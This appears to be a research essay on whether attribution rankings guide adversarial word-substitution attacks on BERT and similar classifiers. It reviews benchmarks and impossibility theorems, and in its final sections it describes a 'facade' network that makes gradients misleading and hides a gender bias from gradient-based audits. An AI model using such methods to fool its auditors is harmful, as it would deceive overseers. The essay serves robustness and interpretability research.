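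Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, found that the limits in this benchmark are very strict. The embedding space that supplies the synonyms contains 65,713 words. If a substitute must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original word, the average word has 0.72 substitutes. Words with any substitute have 2.63 on average, and the other constraints remove some of those. With so few substitutes, even a perfect ranking would be worth computing only if the text had a single weak word.

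Their query counts match the arithmetic. Under the strict limits, deletion ranking used 30 queries per text on Movie Reviews, and random order used 12.5. When they removed the limits and let the attack choose among the 50 nearest neighbours of each word, deletion ranking used fewer queries than random order, 148 against 173.

### Choosing the substitutes at random too

Berger and colleagues also ran a baseline with much less guidance than the shuffled search. It visits the words in random order and draws one random substitute for each, keeping the substitute if it lowers the model's confidence and otherwise restoring the original. Setting it beside their results for the other two searches separates the value of testing substitutes from the value of ranking words. The target is BERT, and the figures are attack success rates:

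| Order of words | Choice of substitute | Movie Reviews, strict limits | SNLI, strict limits | Movie Reviews, no limits | SNLI, no limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | One at random | 11.5% | 10.1% | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| Random | Best after testing all | 16.8% | 18.3% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Deletion ranking | Best after testing all | 17.0% | 18.7% | 99.8% | 100% |

Testing the substitutes added 5 to 8 points under the strict limits and about 30 without them. Ranking the words as well added at most another 0.4 points. Repeated runs of the random order on Movie Reviews varied by about 0.5 points, so a gain of 0.2 there is indistinguishable from chance. The comparison doesn't include a deletion ranking with random substitutes, and a ranking might add more to a search that can't test its substitutes.

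Random sampling can nearly close the remaining gap if it runs long enough. In another version, the attack goes through the text repeatedly, drawing new random substitutes until the label flips or it reaches a maximum number of draws. It succeeded on 17.3% of Movie Reviews texts and 18.7% of SNLI texts, about the same as deletion ranking. The comparison slightly favors this version, because it can change the same word more than once and the ranked searches cannot. Without the limits, it changed 37.5% of the words in the movie reviews, arguably enough to make them different reviews, compared with 16.4% for deletion ranking.

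Even a rule that uses no scores did reasonably well. Always inserting the permitted word farthest from the original in the embedding space flipped 78% of the film reviews and 81% of the SNLI texts when there were no limits, while always inserting the closest word flipped 56% and 58%. The size of the change evidently explains much of the success.

Berger and colleagues concluded that the target models break too easily and the constraints are too strict for the benchmark to support meaningful research on search methods. The texts seem to divide into those with an easily found failure and those where the limits leave almost nothing to find, which would explain why most attacks under the strict limits failed even though the models break easily. On Movie Reviews, the most successful method, particle swarm optimization, needed about 2,456 queries per text to reach 22.0%, while random order reached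 16.8% with 12.5 queries. That gap of 5.2 percentage points leaves little room for a better ranking to improve on random order.

The arithmetic implies that order matters least for short texts with two or three substitutes per word, so a result on such texts is weaker evidence against rankings than it first appears. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BufferSearch*, tried the repeated random sampling on long IMDB film reviews, and it reduced BERT's accuracy only from 90.9% to 62.8%. Their own attack, which uses a deletion ranking, reduced it to 11.7% and changed 4.2% of the words instead of 10.7%. But it also used four times as many queries and chose its substitutes differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ranking. It does show that random sampling with a modest number of queries isn't enough on long texts.

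### Deletion scores are queries

Deletion has the best record of the simple rankings. It scores each word by running the target model on the text without that word and recording how far the model's confidence drops. The attack then runs the same model on other altered texts and records the same quantity. When the ranking works, the effect of removing a word has predicted the effect of replacing it. That prediction is useful, but the two sets of experiments are very similar, which weakens the case for counting deletion's success as a success for faithful explanation.

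The more a ranking resembles a trial run of the attack, the closer its results come to those of the full search. PWWS, for example, ranks words by trying every substitute for each one, which is exactly what plain greedy search does in its first round. With BERT, Movie Reviews and HowNet, PWWS used 205 queries and succeeded on 73.6% of texts, close to greedy search's 214 queries and 78.6%. In 8 of the 15 combinations, PWWS used more queries than the greedy search it was meant to speed up.

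One can still call deletion scores faithful, since they measure real effects of deletion. In that sense, guided search does work because the scores are faithful, but this means only that early tests of a model help in choosing later ones, which is consistent with the rival account.

Gradient scores are a fairer test than deletion scores of whether attributions help, because they predict the effect of a change without running the model on the altered text. Their small and uneven lead over random order is therefore more informative than deletion's larger one. Testers often choose gradient scores for speed. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, replaced the deletion ranking in TextFooler with a gradient ranking, and the time to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews fell from 17,268 seconds to 8,760. Their timing comparison didn't include a random order, which needs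 no ranking step.

More recent evidence for gradients comes from work on defence. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) describes a detector for words an attacker may have swapped. Among the importance scores it compares, gradient attribution most consistently ranked the altered words highest. An attention-based score did notably worse on word swaps but remained competitive on character changes. So gradients can locate the cause of a failure that has already happened. An attacker has a harder task, because the attacker has only the original text, which doesn't yet contain the word that will cause the failure.

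Attacks on image classifiers can succeed so often without an attribution map that a map has little to add. In *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) attacked a classifier that first assigns an image to one of eight broad categories and then to a narrower class. Their attack uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction back through the network to score each pixel, and alters the image so that relevance shifts from the original category to its nearest rival. It changed the broad category assigned to 87.1% to 99.3% of images, depending on how large a change they permitted. DeepFool and PGD, two standard attacks that work directly on the classifier's outputs, changed it for 100% of images, and DeepFool made much smaller changes overall. Heidarizadeh and colleagues aimed for attacks that people can interpret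 and didn't claim a higher success rate. They ran no version with a scrambled relevance map, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the relevance scores contributed.

### Rankings borrowed from other models

If a ranking helps because it faithfully reflects what the target model relies on, a ranking from a different model should help much less. Several attacks use rankings from other models to save queries, so their results are a rough test of this prediction.

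In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) take attention weights from a separate network, not from the model they attack. They use a network trained on Yelp to attack a model trained on IMDB, and vice versa. They multiply each word's weight by a second score, which comes from the target model. To compute this score, they group the texts produced by replacing the word with each of its substitutes, query the target with one text from each group, and record the largest drop in confidence.

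Unlike most work of this kind, the paper includes a random order and tests each score separately. Against BERT on IMDB, random order succeeded on 90.5% of reviews and changed 13.3% of the words. The borrowed attention weights alone raised success to 94.0% and cut the words changed to 9.3%. The target's own scores alone gave 95.3% and 8.0%, and combining the two gave 96.4% and 7.5%. The borrowed weights came from a network that had never seen the target or its training data, yet they alone achieved more than half of the combined method's improvement over random order in both measures. On Yelp, the borrowed weights succeeded slightly more often than the target's scores, 91.0% against 90.2%.

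This is good evidence that part of a ranking's value is general knowledge about reviews, such as which words tend to carry an opinion. Whether attention weights explain even their own network is a separate dispute. With the borrowed attention ranking alone, the attack changed fewer words than with a random order but used more queries on IMDB (851 against 508), even though computing attention takes no queries. The reason may be that the words attention favours have many more substitutes to test.

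*Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) uses an existing explanation method in full. It trains one network to select a few words from a text and another to predict the label from those words alone, so that the first learns which words are informative. The training reviews come from a different dataset than the target model's. During an attack, the first network ranks the words without querying the target. Against BERT trained on IMDB, the attack reduced accuracy to 11.3% using 874 queries, compared with 11.9% using 981 queries for TextFooler's deletion ranking.

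This apparent success for borrowed explanations was not compared with a random order. The selector's attack changed more words than TextFooler in all eight pairings of target and dataset, and used fewer queries in seven of them. A random order would probably show much the same pattern, since it also needs no queries for deletion scores and changes more words. The saving in queries was also smaller than expected on IMDB, where reviews average 215 words. Skipping the deletion queries should save roughly 200 per review, but the attack saved only between 40 and 107, which suggests that it used much of the difference on words that were less worth changing. The paper also reports results only for the training dataset that worked best for each target.

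A follow-up paper, *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2021), trained the selector on the target model's own predictions instead of the dataset's labels. This should help if knowledge of the particular target matters. In three of four cases the attack needed between 4% and 14% fewer queries, but in the fourth it needed 48% more. Letting the selector learn from sentences in the target's own test set changed the query counts by 5% or less. The attacks already reduced accuracy to below 5% in every case, so success rates had little room to improve, but better rankings should still have reduced the number of queries. Knowledge of the target seems to have helped a little, but not reliably.

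An attack can also rank words using the target model's responses without explaining any of its predictions. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, keep a record of earlier queries and whether each one fooled the model. A logistic regression on this record gives each word a coefficient for how strongly it is associated with success, and the attack on the next text starts with the words that have the highest coefficients. On IMDB, this ranking reduced TextFooler's average number of queries from 1,134 to 430. The model's accuracy after the attack also fell slightly, from 13.6% to 12.1%, while the share of words changed rose from 6.1% to 8.7%.

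Li and Yang point out that importance in their method no longer means contribution to the prediction. A word's score comes from what happened when the attack changed other texts, so it reflects the model's weak spots and can't be a faithful account of why the model classified this text as it did. The paper has no random-order control, so we don't know how much of the saving comes from skipping the deletion queries. Still, the method shows that model-specific information can guide an attack without being an attribution.

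Lv and colleagues use the same kind of history to choose replacements. They keep the deletion ranking, record how much each swap in earlier texts lowered the model's confidence, and use a statistical test to discard substitutes that have done poorly. This reduced the number of queries by about a third on average. Swaps that work in one review evidently tend to work in others, as one would expect if the model has persistent weaknesses.

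Adversarial texts transfer between models much less well than rankings do. Lv and colleagues altered IMDB reviews in ways that reduced an LSTM's accuracy to 0.3%, but BERT still classified 81.7% of the same altered reviews correctly. A ranking from another model can indicate where to edit a text, but the attack still has to query the target model to find a change that causes an error.

### Attacks from 2025

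Borrowed scores also guide a more recent attack on software that detects machine-written text. In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could see only the detector's verdicts, so they computed gradient norms on an openly available model and trained a small network to predict them. They also used the detector's own predictions to tune this network, so the ranking is only partly borrowed. The attack succeeded 96.6% of the time, with a quarter of the queries used by earlier methods. Those figures don't show how much the ranking contributed, because the attack also generates replacements in its own way and afterwards undoes any changes it didn't need.

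The ranking has a larger role in this design than in the searches Yoo and colleagues compared. Besides setting the order, it selects a fixed number of tokens, and the attack can't change any others, so it can't correct a bad choice later. The attack also tries only one replacement at each position before moving on, so its success should depend much more on whether the ranking picks the right positions.

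Attackers often can't see a large language model's probabilities or gradients. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) gets around this by asking the model how confident it is. The paper tests the attack on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using sentiment, news topics and yes-or-no questions. The attack asks for several guesses at the answer, then for a confidence rating for each guess, from "lowest" to "highest", and combines these into an estimated probability. It chooses up to five words at random, tries synonyms for each, and keeps any that lower the estimate.

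This attack fooled the models more often than the best earlier method that sees only the final answer, and it used fewer queries. It did this without an importance ranking, because the feedback after each swap was enough to guide it. Formento and colleagues believe the lack of such feedback limits other attacks on models that reveal only their answers. Both target models are far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, and we don't yet know how much the order of changes matters on those larger systems.

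## The case that common attributions answer a different question

On this view, an importance ranking can be entirely accurate and still guide an attack badly, because an attribution usually describes how input features contributed to the output the model gave, while an attacker needs to know which permitted change to the input would produce a different output.

### Contribution and sensitivity

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years as $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$, and the person puts \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second. The first contributes \$105,000 to the prediction and the second only \$10,000. But an extra dollar in the second adds almost ten times as much as one in the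 first, so ranking the investments by slope reverses the order.

Ancona and colleagues call the contributions global attributions and the slopes local attributions. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and deletion scores are global, while a plain gradient is local. They name adversarial attacks as a practical use for local attributions.

The model in this example is linear, so curvature can't explain why the two rankings differ. The right ranking depends on which changes are possible. Someone who can take away \$100 does the most damage by taking it from the second investment, while someone who can wipe out a whole investment should choose the first. Deleting a word is like wiping out an investment. Replacing it with a synonym falls between these two kinds of change, and neither ranking is obviously right for it.

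The number of features an attacker can change also matters. Ancona and colleagues took an image of a handwritten zero and blanked out its pixels in the order ranked by different attribution methods. Ranking by deletion score lowered the network's output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients had lowered it further. Deletion scores measure each pixel separately, so they miss the joint effect of pixels that hardly matter alone. They also proved that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the five global methods they studied can give scores that add up to the effect of removing a group of features for groups of every size. An attacker limited to five pixels may therefore need a different ranking from one allowed fifty, even for the same image.

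### Two models with the same scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known formal version of this view. Its main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients.

A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output over the baseline inputs:

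$$\sum_i\phi_i(f,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}\big[f(X')\big]$$

Here $X'$ is a randomly drawn baseline input, or a fixed one if the method uses a single baseline. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two models, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

These properties sound like virtues, and researchers often treat them as such. But consider an additive model, $f(x)=\sum_i g_i(x_i)$, in which each feature has a separate term. SHAP (in its usual form) and integrated gradients both give feature $i$ the score

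$$\phi_i=g_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}\big[g_i(X'_i)\big]$$

The score depends on the value of $g_i$ at the input and its average over the baselines. It doesn't depend on whether $g_i$ is rising or falling at the input, which someone planning a small change would want to know.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of attributions as a hypothesis test. A tester must decide from the scores alone whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly. The sensitivity of the tester's rule is its probability of answering "rising" when the output rises, and its specificity is its probability of answering "falling" when the output falls. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. A tester who ignores the scores and answers "rising" with probability $p$ has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1-p$, which add up to 1. They prove that no rule based on complete and linear attributions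 can achieve a higher total if the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

The proof constructs two models that have the same output at $x$, but one model's output rises there and the other's falls. It then alters both models away from $x$, where the baseline inputs lie, until their average outputs over the baselines are equal. The formula now gives them the same score, although their behaviour near $x$ hasn't changed. Any rule based only on the score therefore has the same probability $p$ of answering "rising" for both models. Its sensitivity is then at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$, so it does no better than guessing.

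### The example of $x^2-x$

Let $f(x)=x^2-x$, with a single feature whose value is 1, and let the baseline be $+\sqrt{0.6}$ or $-\sqrt{0.6}$ with equal probability. The output at $x=1$ is 0. Over the two baselines, $x^2$ is always 0.6 and $x$ averages 0, so the average output is 0.6, and by completeness the score must be $0-0.6=-0.6$. The slope, $2x-1$, is $+1$ at the input.

The straight line $0.6(1-x)$ has the same output at $x=1$ and the same score, but slopes the other way:

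| | $x^2-x$ | $0.6(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at $x=1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Average output over the baselines | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Attribution score | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Slope at $x=1$ | +1 | −0.6 |
| Output at $x=1.1$ | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Output at $x=0.9$ | −0.09 | 0.06 |

Suppose a tester wants to lower the output. The feature's value is above the baseline average and its score is negative, so the tester may conclude that raising the value further will lower the output. Doing so lowers the output for the straight line but raises it for $x^2-x$.

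The score of −0.6 nevertheless correctly describes the effect of replacing the feature with a randomly chosen baseline value, which raises the output by 0.6 on average. The baseline $+\sqrt{0.6}$ lowers the output by 0.17, and $-\sqrt{0.6}$ raises it by 1.37. The tester mistakenly uses this average over two large replacements to predict the effect of one small step.

Text attacks seldom use the sign of a score to choose a direction, because they test substitutes and keep whichever works. They use the size of the score to decide which word to try first, which can also mislead. If the two baseline values are 0 and 1, $x^2-x$ is zero at both and at the input, so the score is 0 and the feature goes to the bottom of the ranking, although its slope is still $+1$. Sundararajan and colleagues' levelled-off function shows the opposite error, since integrated gradients gives it a score of 1 at a point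 where small changes don't affect the output.

### Small changes and whole words

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient, which is not a complete method, is reliable for small enough changes. How small depends on how sharply the function bends. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, moving a distance $t$ changes the output by $t$ times the slope, give or take $\tfrac12\beta t^2$. The gradient therefore predicts the direction of the change correctly whenever

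$$t<\frac{2\,|f'(x)|}{\beta}$$

For $x^2-x$ at $x=1$, the slope is 1 and $\beta$ is 2, so the gradient is reliable up to a distance of 1. Decreasing $x$ by $t$ changes the output by exactly $-t+t^2$. The output is 0.25 lower at $t=0.5$, unchanged at $t=1$, and 0.75 higher at $t=1.5$, where the gradient predicts a fall of 1.5.

An attacker who changes pixels can often keep each change below such a limit, but a substitute word may lie well beyond it. The same problem arises in RNA, where a mutation replaces one of four letters with another. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* notes that the gradient represents an infinitesimal change, not a full substitution, and adapts integrated gradients as a closer approximation.

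So despite the theorem, a global attribution may suit whole-word swaps better than a gradient, because the theorem is about behaviour near the input and a word swap is often a larger change. But the baseline has to resemble the replacement word. Using an all-zeros embedding or a placeholder estimates the effect of removing "superb", which may differ a lot from the effect of replacing it with "magnificent".

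This mismatch disappears completely if the baseline is the same review with "magnificent" in place of "superb". The two texts then differ at only one position, so by completeness the score for that position exactly equals the effect of the swap. However, querying the model once with the altered review gives the same number with less computation, because attribution requires gradients at many points between the two texts.

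### How trained networks behave

The theorem is a worst-case result. For every way of reading the scores, there is some model on which that reading fails, but the theorem doesn't show how often this happens with networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on tabular and image data. SHAP and integrated gradients often performed close to random guessing there too, so the problem isn't confined to specially constructed functions.

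Other evidence suggests that attributions often work better on trained networks than in the worst case. In the digit experiment of Ignatiev and colleagues, SHAP's top pixels overlapped with the smallest label-flipping sets about five times as much as expected by chance. Pixels in those sets could change by any amount, though, and a score can be fairly good at picking out such pixels but poor at indicating which way to change them.

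The theorem also doesn't cover the rankings that text attackers use most. Deletion scores aren't complete, because in Sarpong and Commey's multiplication example they add up to 2, although the output differs from the baseline output by only 1. Gradient norms and attention weights aren't complete either. But similar reasoning applies to deletion, because the scores for a text of $n$ words depend only on the model's outputs for $n+1$ texts. Two models could give identical outputs for all of those texts and respond quite differently to every synonym. Yoo and colleagues' experiments suggest that BERT's responses to deletions and synonyms are at least somewhat related, since its deletion scores usually helped choose which words to replace, though often not much.

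The best measurements of how far gradients can be trusted come from research on recourse, which looks for changes that would turn a rejection into an approval. Mathematically this is very close to an attack, as both look for a change that carries an input across a model's decision boundary. Yueksel (2026), in *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse*, studied the simplest method, which moves a rejected person's features in the direction of the gradient by exactly the distance at which a linear model would reach the boundary:

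$$d=\frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert}$$

For a two-class model, this is also one step of the DeepFool attack. Whether the step reaches the boundary depends mostly on how the output curves along the way. The step goes slightly too far if the output curves upwards and falls short if it curves downwards. Across 80 small networks, the share of people for whom the step succeeded correlated almost perfectly with the share for whom the output curved upwards ($r=0.985$).

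The step succeeded for every rejected person in German, a credit dataset, and for 73.6% in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending. These rates are far better than the worst case would suggest, even though the calculation uses one gradient and no trial runs. But they come from shallow networks with continuous features, which are much easier for gradient methods than text is.

A success rate can fall sharply while the gradient becomes a more accurate guide to the model. On COMPAS, smoothing the network with a training penalty that keeps gradients close to a fixed size cut the linear estimate's average error in the distance to the boundary from 0.070 to 0.014. But the success rate fell to 31.7%, because the step stopped just short of the boundary more often. This hardly matters to an attacker, since a slightly longer step would fix many of these near misses.

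Yueksel also proves a result for gradients that resembles the impossibility theorem. Two models can have the same output and gradient at a point but curve in opposite directions, so any rule that uses only the output and gradient must either fall short on one model or go too far on the other. Running the model once at the end of the proposed step provides most of the missing information. When more queries are possible, Yueksel recommends testing points along the line until the decision changes.

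Ancona and colleagues found that on Inception V3, a large image classifier from 2015, all the gradient-based global methods they tested were poor at predicting whether removing pixels would raise or lower the output. The methods were far more accurate on small networks, and they all agreed on a shallow sentiment classifier because it behaved almost linearly.

### How simple a model has to be

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, try to specify when a model is simple enough for its explanations to be useful. They start with all the models a user considers possible, keep those that match the known prediction, and then keep only those that also match the explanation. An explanation is informative if this last step rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs. Otherwise, the user learns nothing from it about how the model behaves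 elsewhere.

By this standard, gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function. For example, a straight line can have wiggles too small to notice, and the wiggle at $x$ can give the gradient any value without visibly changing the line. Limiting only the size of the gradient doesn't help, but also limiting how quickly it can change makes it informative. This fits with the gradient's reliability for small changes to the input, because the user needs that second limit to know how small the changes must be.

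The result for SHAP fits the third view especially well. Günther and colleagues consider additive models built from decision trees of any depth. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in these models, so it is as faithful as an attribution can be, but it is uninformative about predictions on other inputs. A deep enough tree can produce any contributions for the explained input and still make arbitrary predictions almost everywhere else. For single trees, limiting the depth makes SHAP informative.

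Collecting explanations for any finite number of inputs doesn't solve the problem. Günther and colleagues prove this for gradients, SHAP and counterfactual explanations (altered inputs that receive a different label). A red teamer who finds an adversarial example has found such a counterfactual. Unless the model is known to be fairly simple, the red teamer can't use that example to prove anything about the inputs around it.

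This standard is much stricter than a search for failures needs. Günther and colleagues ask what a user can rule out with certainty, and leave merely probable conclusions to future work. An attacker can act on a hint that is right 60% of the time, since a wrong guess wastes only a few queries. Günther and colleagues also say that explanations can still be good heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, and they limit their theory to tabular data. Their results are strong evidence against using attributions to certify that a model is safe, but weak evidence against using them to choose what to test first.

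*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) separately proves, in Lean, that no ranking of features that carry overlapping information can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here refers to ordering the features, not to scores adding up. The proof relies on the fact that different models can fit the same data equally well. The paper suggests averaging attributions over many models, but the averaged attributions no longer separate features within an overlapping group. Someone attacking one particular model may not need a ranking that also holds for other equally accurate models, and averaging could even hide the details that make that model vulnerable.

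### Scoring the change itself

If attributions don't measure what a tester wants to know, an obvious remedy is to measure it directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task. To learn how small changes to an input affect the output, for example, a tester would sample points near that input and record the outputs. They argue that this approach can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex, and they prove a guarantee for it.

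The guarantee can require many evaluations of the model, about 20,000 in one calculation. The text attacks of Yoo, Berger and their colleagues typically used between a dozen and a few thousand queries per text. Finding a failure usually takes far fewer runs than measuring behaviour precisely. If 1% of the permitted changes cause a failure, about 300 random tries give a 95% chance of finding at least one, and if 0.1% do, about 3,000 tries give the same chance.

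Random sampling also lets a tester estimate how common failures could be, even when it finds none. If 20,000 random changes produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.015% of the permitted changes cause one. An unsuccessful guided search doesn't allow this estimate, because the changes it tries depend on the ranking. Even after random sampling finds nothing, rare failures may exist, and a determined attacker may still find one.

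Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, turned the same idea into an attribution score. Their subject is lending, where US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and companies often pick these reasons with SHAP or LIME. The responsiveness score of a feature is the share of permitted changes to that feature alone that would get the application approved:

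$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\big(f(x')=\text{approved}\ \big|\ x'\in R_j(x)\big)$$

where $R_j(x)$ contains every version of the application that the person could reach by changing feature $j$. In one of their examples, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Reducing the number of loans to two or zero would bring approval, but reducing it to one would not, so that feature scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works and scores 1. Age scores 0, because the applicant can't change it.

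For one person rejected by a model trained on real credit data, none of the four features with the highest SHAP scores offered a way to approval. Some, such as age, were impossible to change, and no permitted change to the others would have reversed the decision. The only two features that did offer a way were monthly income and having multiple credit lines, and neither was in the top four. Cheon and colleagues accept that attribution methods can correctly identify the main factors behind a prediction, but they object that a person may not be able to use those factors to change the outcome.

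The same score would suit a text attack, with synonyms as the permitted changes. In the invented film review, "superb" would score 0 because none of its three synonyms flips the label on its own, and "ending" would score at least 1/3 because "finale" does. But scoring all six words takes 18 queries, more than the 13 that the whole ranked attack used, and testing "finale" to compute the score would already reveal the failure that the scores were meant to help find.

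Responsiveness scores can also miss failures that require changing several features together. If changing any one feature alone doesn't alter the prediction, every feature scores 0, as every word did under deletion in the example with A, B and C. Cheon and colleagues recognise this and suggest warning people when approval may require changing several features together.

Other researchers have responded by dropping one or both of the properties in the impossibility theorem. *Prospector Heads* (2024) presents an attribution method designed to be neither complete nor linear, citing Bilodeau and colleagues as a main motivation. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness as too restrictive but keeps linearity, and builds attributions from very simple functions whose explanations are uncontroversial. Avoiding the theorem's conditions doesn't guarantee informative attributions,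 though. Günther and colleagues show that the plain gradient, which isn't complete, can be just as uninformative as SHAP when the model may be arbitrarily complex.

A more modest response is to state the question that the scores answer. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that a language model's attribution score has no fixed meaning until its user specifies which output it explains, how that output is measured, what stays fixed, how the model generates text, and which parts of the input can receive credit. A test of faithfulness should then change only those parts and measure only that output. For guided search, the user would also need to specify which changes are permitted, because a score that is accurate for deleting a word may be inaccurate for replacing it.

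## What happens to guided search when the gradients are made misleading

If guided search works because gradients carry true information about the target model, making the gradients misleading without changing the model's answers should worsen the search. This tests the causal claim more directly than comparing rankings, because the model's mistakes stay the same and only the guidance changes. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) ran this test on BERT in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*. People who design defences for image classifiers have run very similar tests many times, often by accident.

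### Adding a facade to BERT

Wang and colleagues took a BERT model already trained for its task and trained a second, much smaller transformer, which they called a facade. They wanted the facade to have large gradients on words of their choosing and to give every label the same probability, so they trained it to minimise

$$-\lambda\sum_{j\in A}a_j\;-\;H\big(g(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the facade, $A$ is the set of words meant to look important, and $a_j$ is word $j$'s share of the total gradient-times-input score, ignoring signs. $H$ is the entropy of the facade's output, which is largest when all labels are equally likely. $A$ held only the first word of the text in one version and the stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") in the other.

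They then added the two networks' outputs, $\tilde f=f_{\text{orig}}+g$, so the gradients add too. The facade adds almost the same amount to every label's score, so it rarely changes the predicted label, but its gradient is much larger than BERT's. The two networks can also share one set of layers, with their weights side by side in larger matrices. The combined model is the size of BERT-large and runs on BERT-large's standard code.

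A function of one variable shows how a network can have steep slopes and a nearly constant output. The function $h(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of the line $x$, but its slope, $1+10\cos(1000x)$, varies between −9 and 11 and is 6.6 at $x=1$. That slope is correct, but by the limit given earlier for trusting a gradient, $2|f'|/\beta$, it is a reliable guide only for moves of up to about 0.001, and a word swap moves the embedding much further.

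The merged classifiers behaved almost exactly like the originals. Accuracy on sentiment was 92.7% before the merge, 92.8% with the first-word facade and 92.2% with the stop-word facade. The merged and original classifiers made the same predictions on 99% of the sentiment inputs and 98% of the SNLI inference inputs. Performance dropped a little more on question answering, where exact answers fell from 77.0% to 73.4% with the stop-word facade.

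### The effect on saliency maps and on the search

The saliency maps changed almost completely. The figures below give the share of texts in which the highest-scoring word was one the facade promoted.

| Task and promoted words | Gradient, before | Gradient, after | Integrated gradients, before | Integrated gradients, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, first word | 8.3% | 99.5% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
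| Sentiment, stop words | 13.9% | 97.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Inference, first word | 0.6% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Inference, stop words | 5.1% | 79.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Question answering, first word | 0.5% | 49.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Question answering, stop words | 12.1% | 40.8% | 7.9% | 13.6% |

Input reduction, which removes low-scoring words, also went wrong. Stop words made up 21.7% of the words left in the sentiment texts before the merge and 61.5% after it. The share rose from 16.0% to 63.1% for inference, but only from 24.2% to 28.1% for question answering. The remaining words still preserve the label, because the procedure checks this at every step, but they no longer show which words mattered in the full text.

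The most important result for guided search comes from HotFlip. Wang and colleagues used a version that replaces the word with the largest gradient norm and repeats until the label changes. Before the merge, 31.7% of sentiment inputs flipped after one swap. With the first-word facade, 31.4% flipped after two. The attack typically used its first swap on the first word, then proceeded much as before. Presumably the facade moved that word to the top of the gradient ranking and left the others in the order set by BERT's own gradient.

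The stop-word facade hampered the attack much more, because the attack worked through the stop words before it reached relevant ones. In the review "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis", the attack replaced "solid" on the original model, but on the merged model it replaced words such as "a" and "of" instead. Wang and colleagues also tried a stronger variant, first fine-tuning BERT itself to have small gradients. The attack then needed 6.6 swaps on average for sentiment and 5.5 for inference.

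The inference result is harder to interpret because the attack there could change only stop words in one of the two sentences. The facade can't have diverted the attack from content words, so any extra swaps must come from trying the stop words in a worse order or from choosing worse replacements.

I think the sentiment result is good evidence that HotFlip uses the information in the gradient, because the merged model had nearly the same failures as the original but the search took longer to find them. But HotFlip depends on the gradient more than most word attacks do. It uses the gradient to choose both the word to replace and its replacement, and runs the model only to check whether the label has changed. The searches that Yoo and Berger and their colleagues studied test every permitted substitute on the model. A misleading ranking would lead to extra queries and unnecessary swaps, but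 these searches would still detect a good substitute when they tested it.

Wang and colleagues also didn't run a random-order control, so their experiment can't show that an ordinary gradient guides the search better than a random order would. Suppose a review has 20 words, of which eight are stop words, and changing any one of three other words would flip the label. A search that tries the words in random order reaches the first of those three at about the fifth position on average. A search that tries all the stop words first and then the rest in random order reaches it at about the eleventh. A misleading gradient can therefore do much worse than a random order, even if an ordinary gradient does hardly any better than one.

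The experiment also does not show how faithful BERT's gradients were before the merge. The merged model is just as accurate as the original even though its gradients are misleading, so high accuracy is not evidence that a model's gradients, including BERT's, are informative.

The same trick can hide a fault from an auditor. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians', after removing most of the female surgeons and male physicians so that it would learn a strong gender bias. At first, gender pronouns received gradient scores 15% above the average word's. Even though the facade model had been built for sentiment and was reused unchanged, merging it with the classifier lowered the pronouns' scores to 56% below average. A tester who followed the gradient ranking would reach the pronouns late, but one who swapped "he" for "she" and reran the model should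 still see the bias, because the merge barely affects the outputs.

### Why integrated gradients mostly resisted

Integrated gradients use an average slope, so rapid rises and falls cancel. For $h(x)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the score is $h(1)-h(0)=1.008$. This is almost the same as the score for the straight line, although the slope of $h$ at the input is 6.6.

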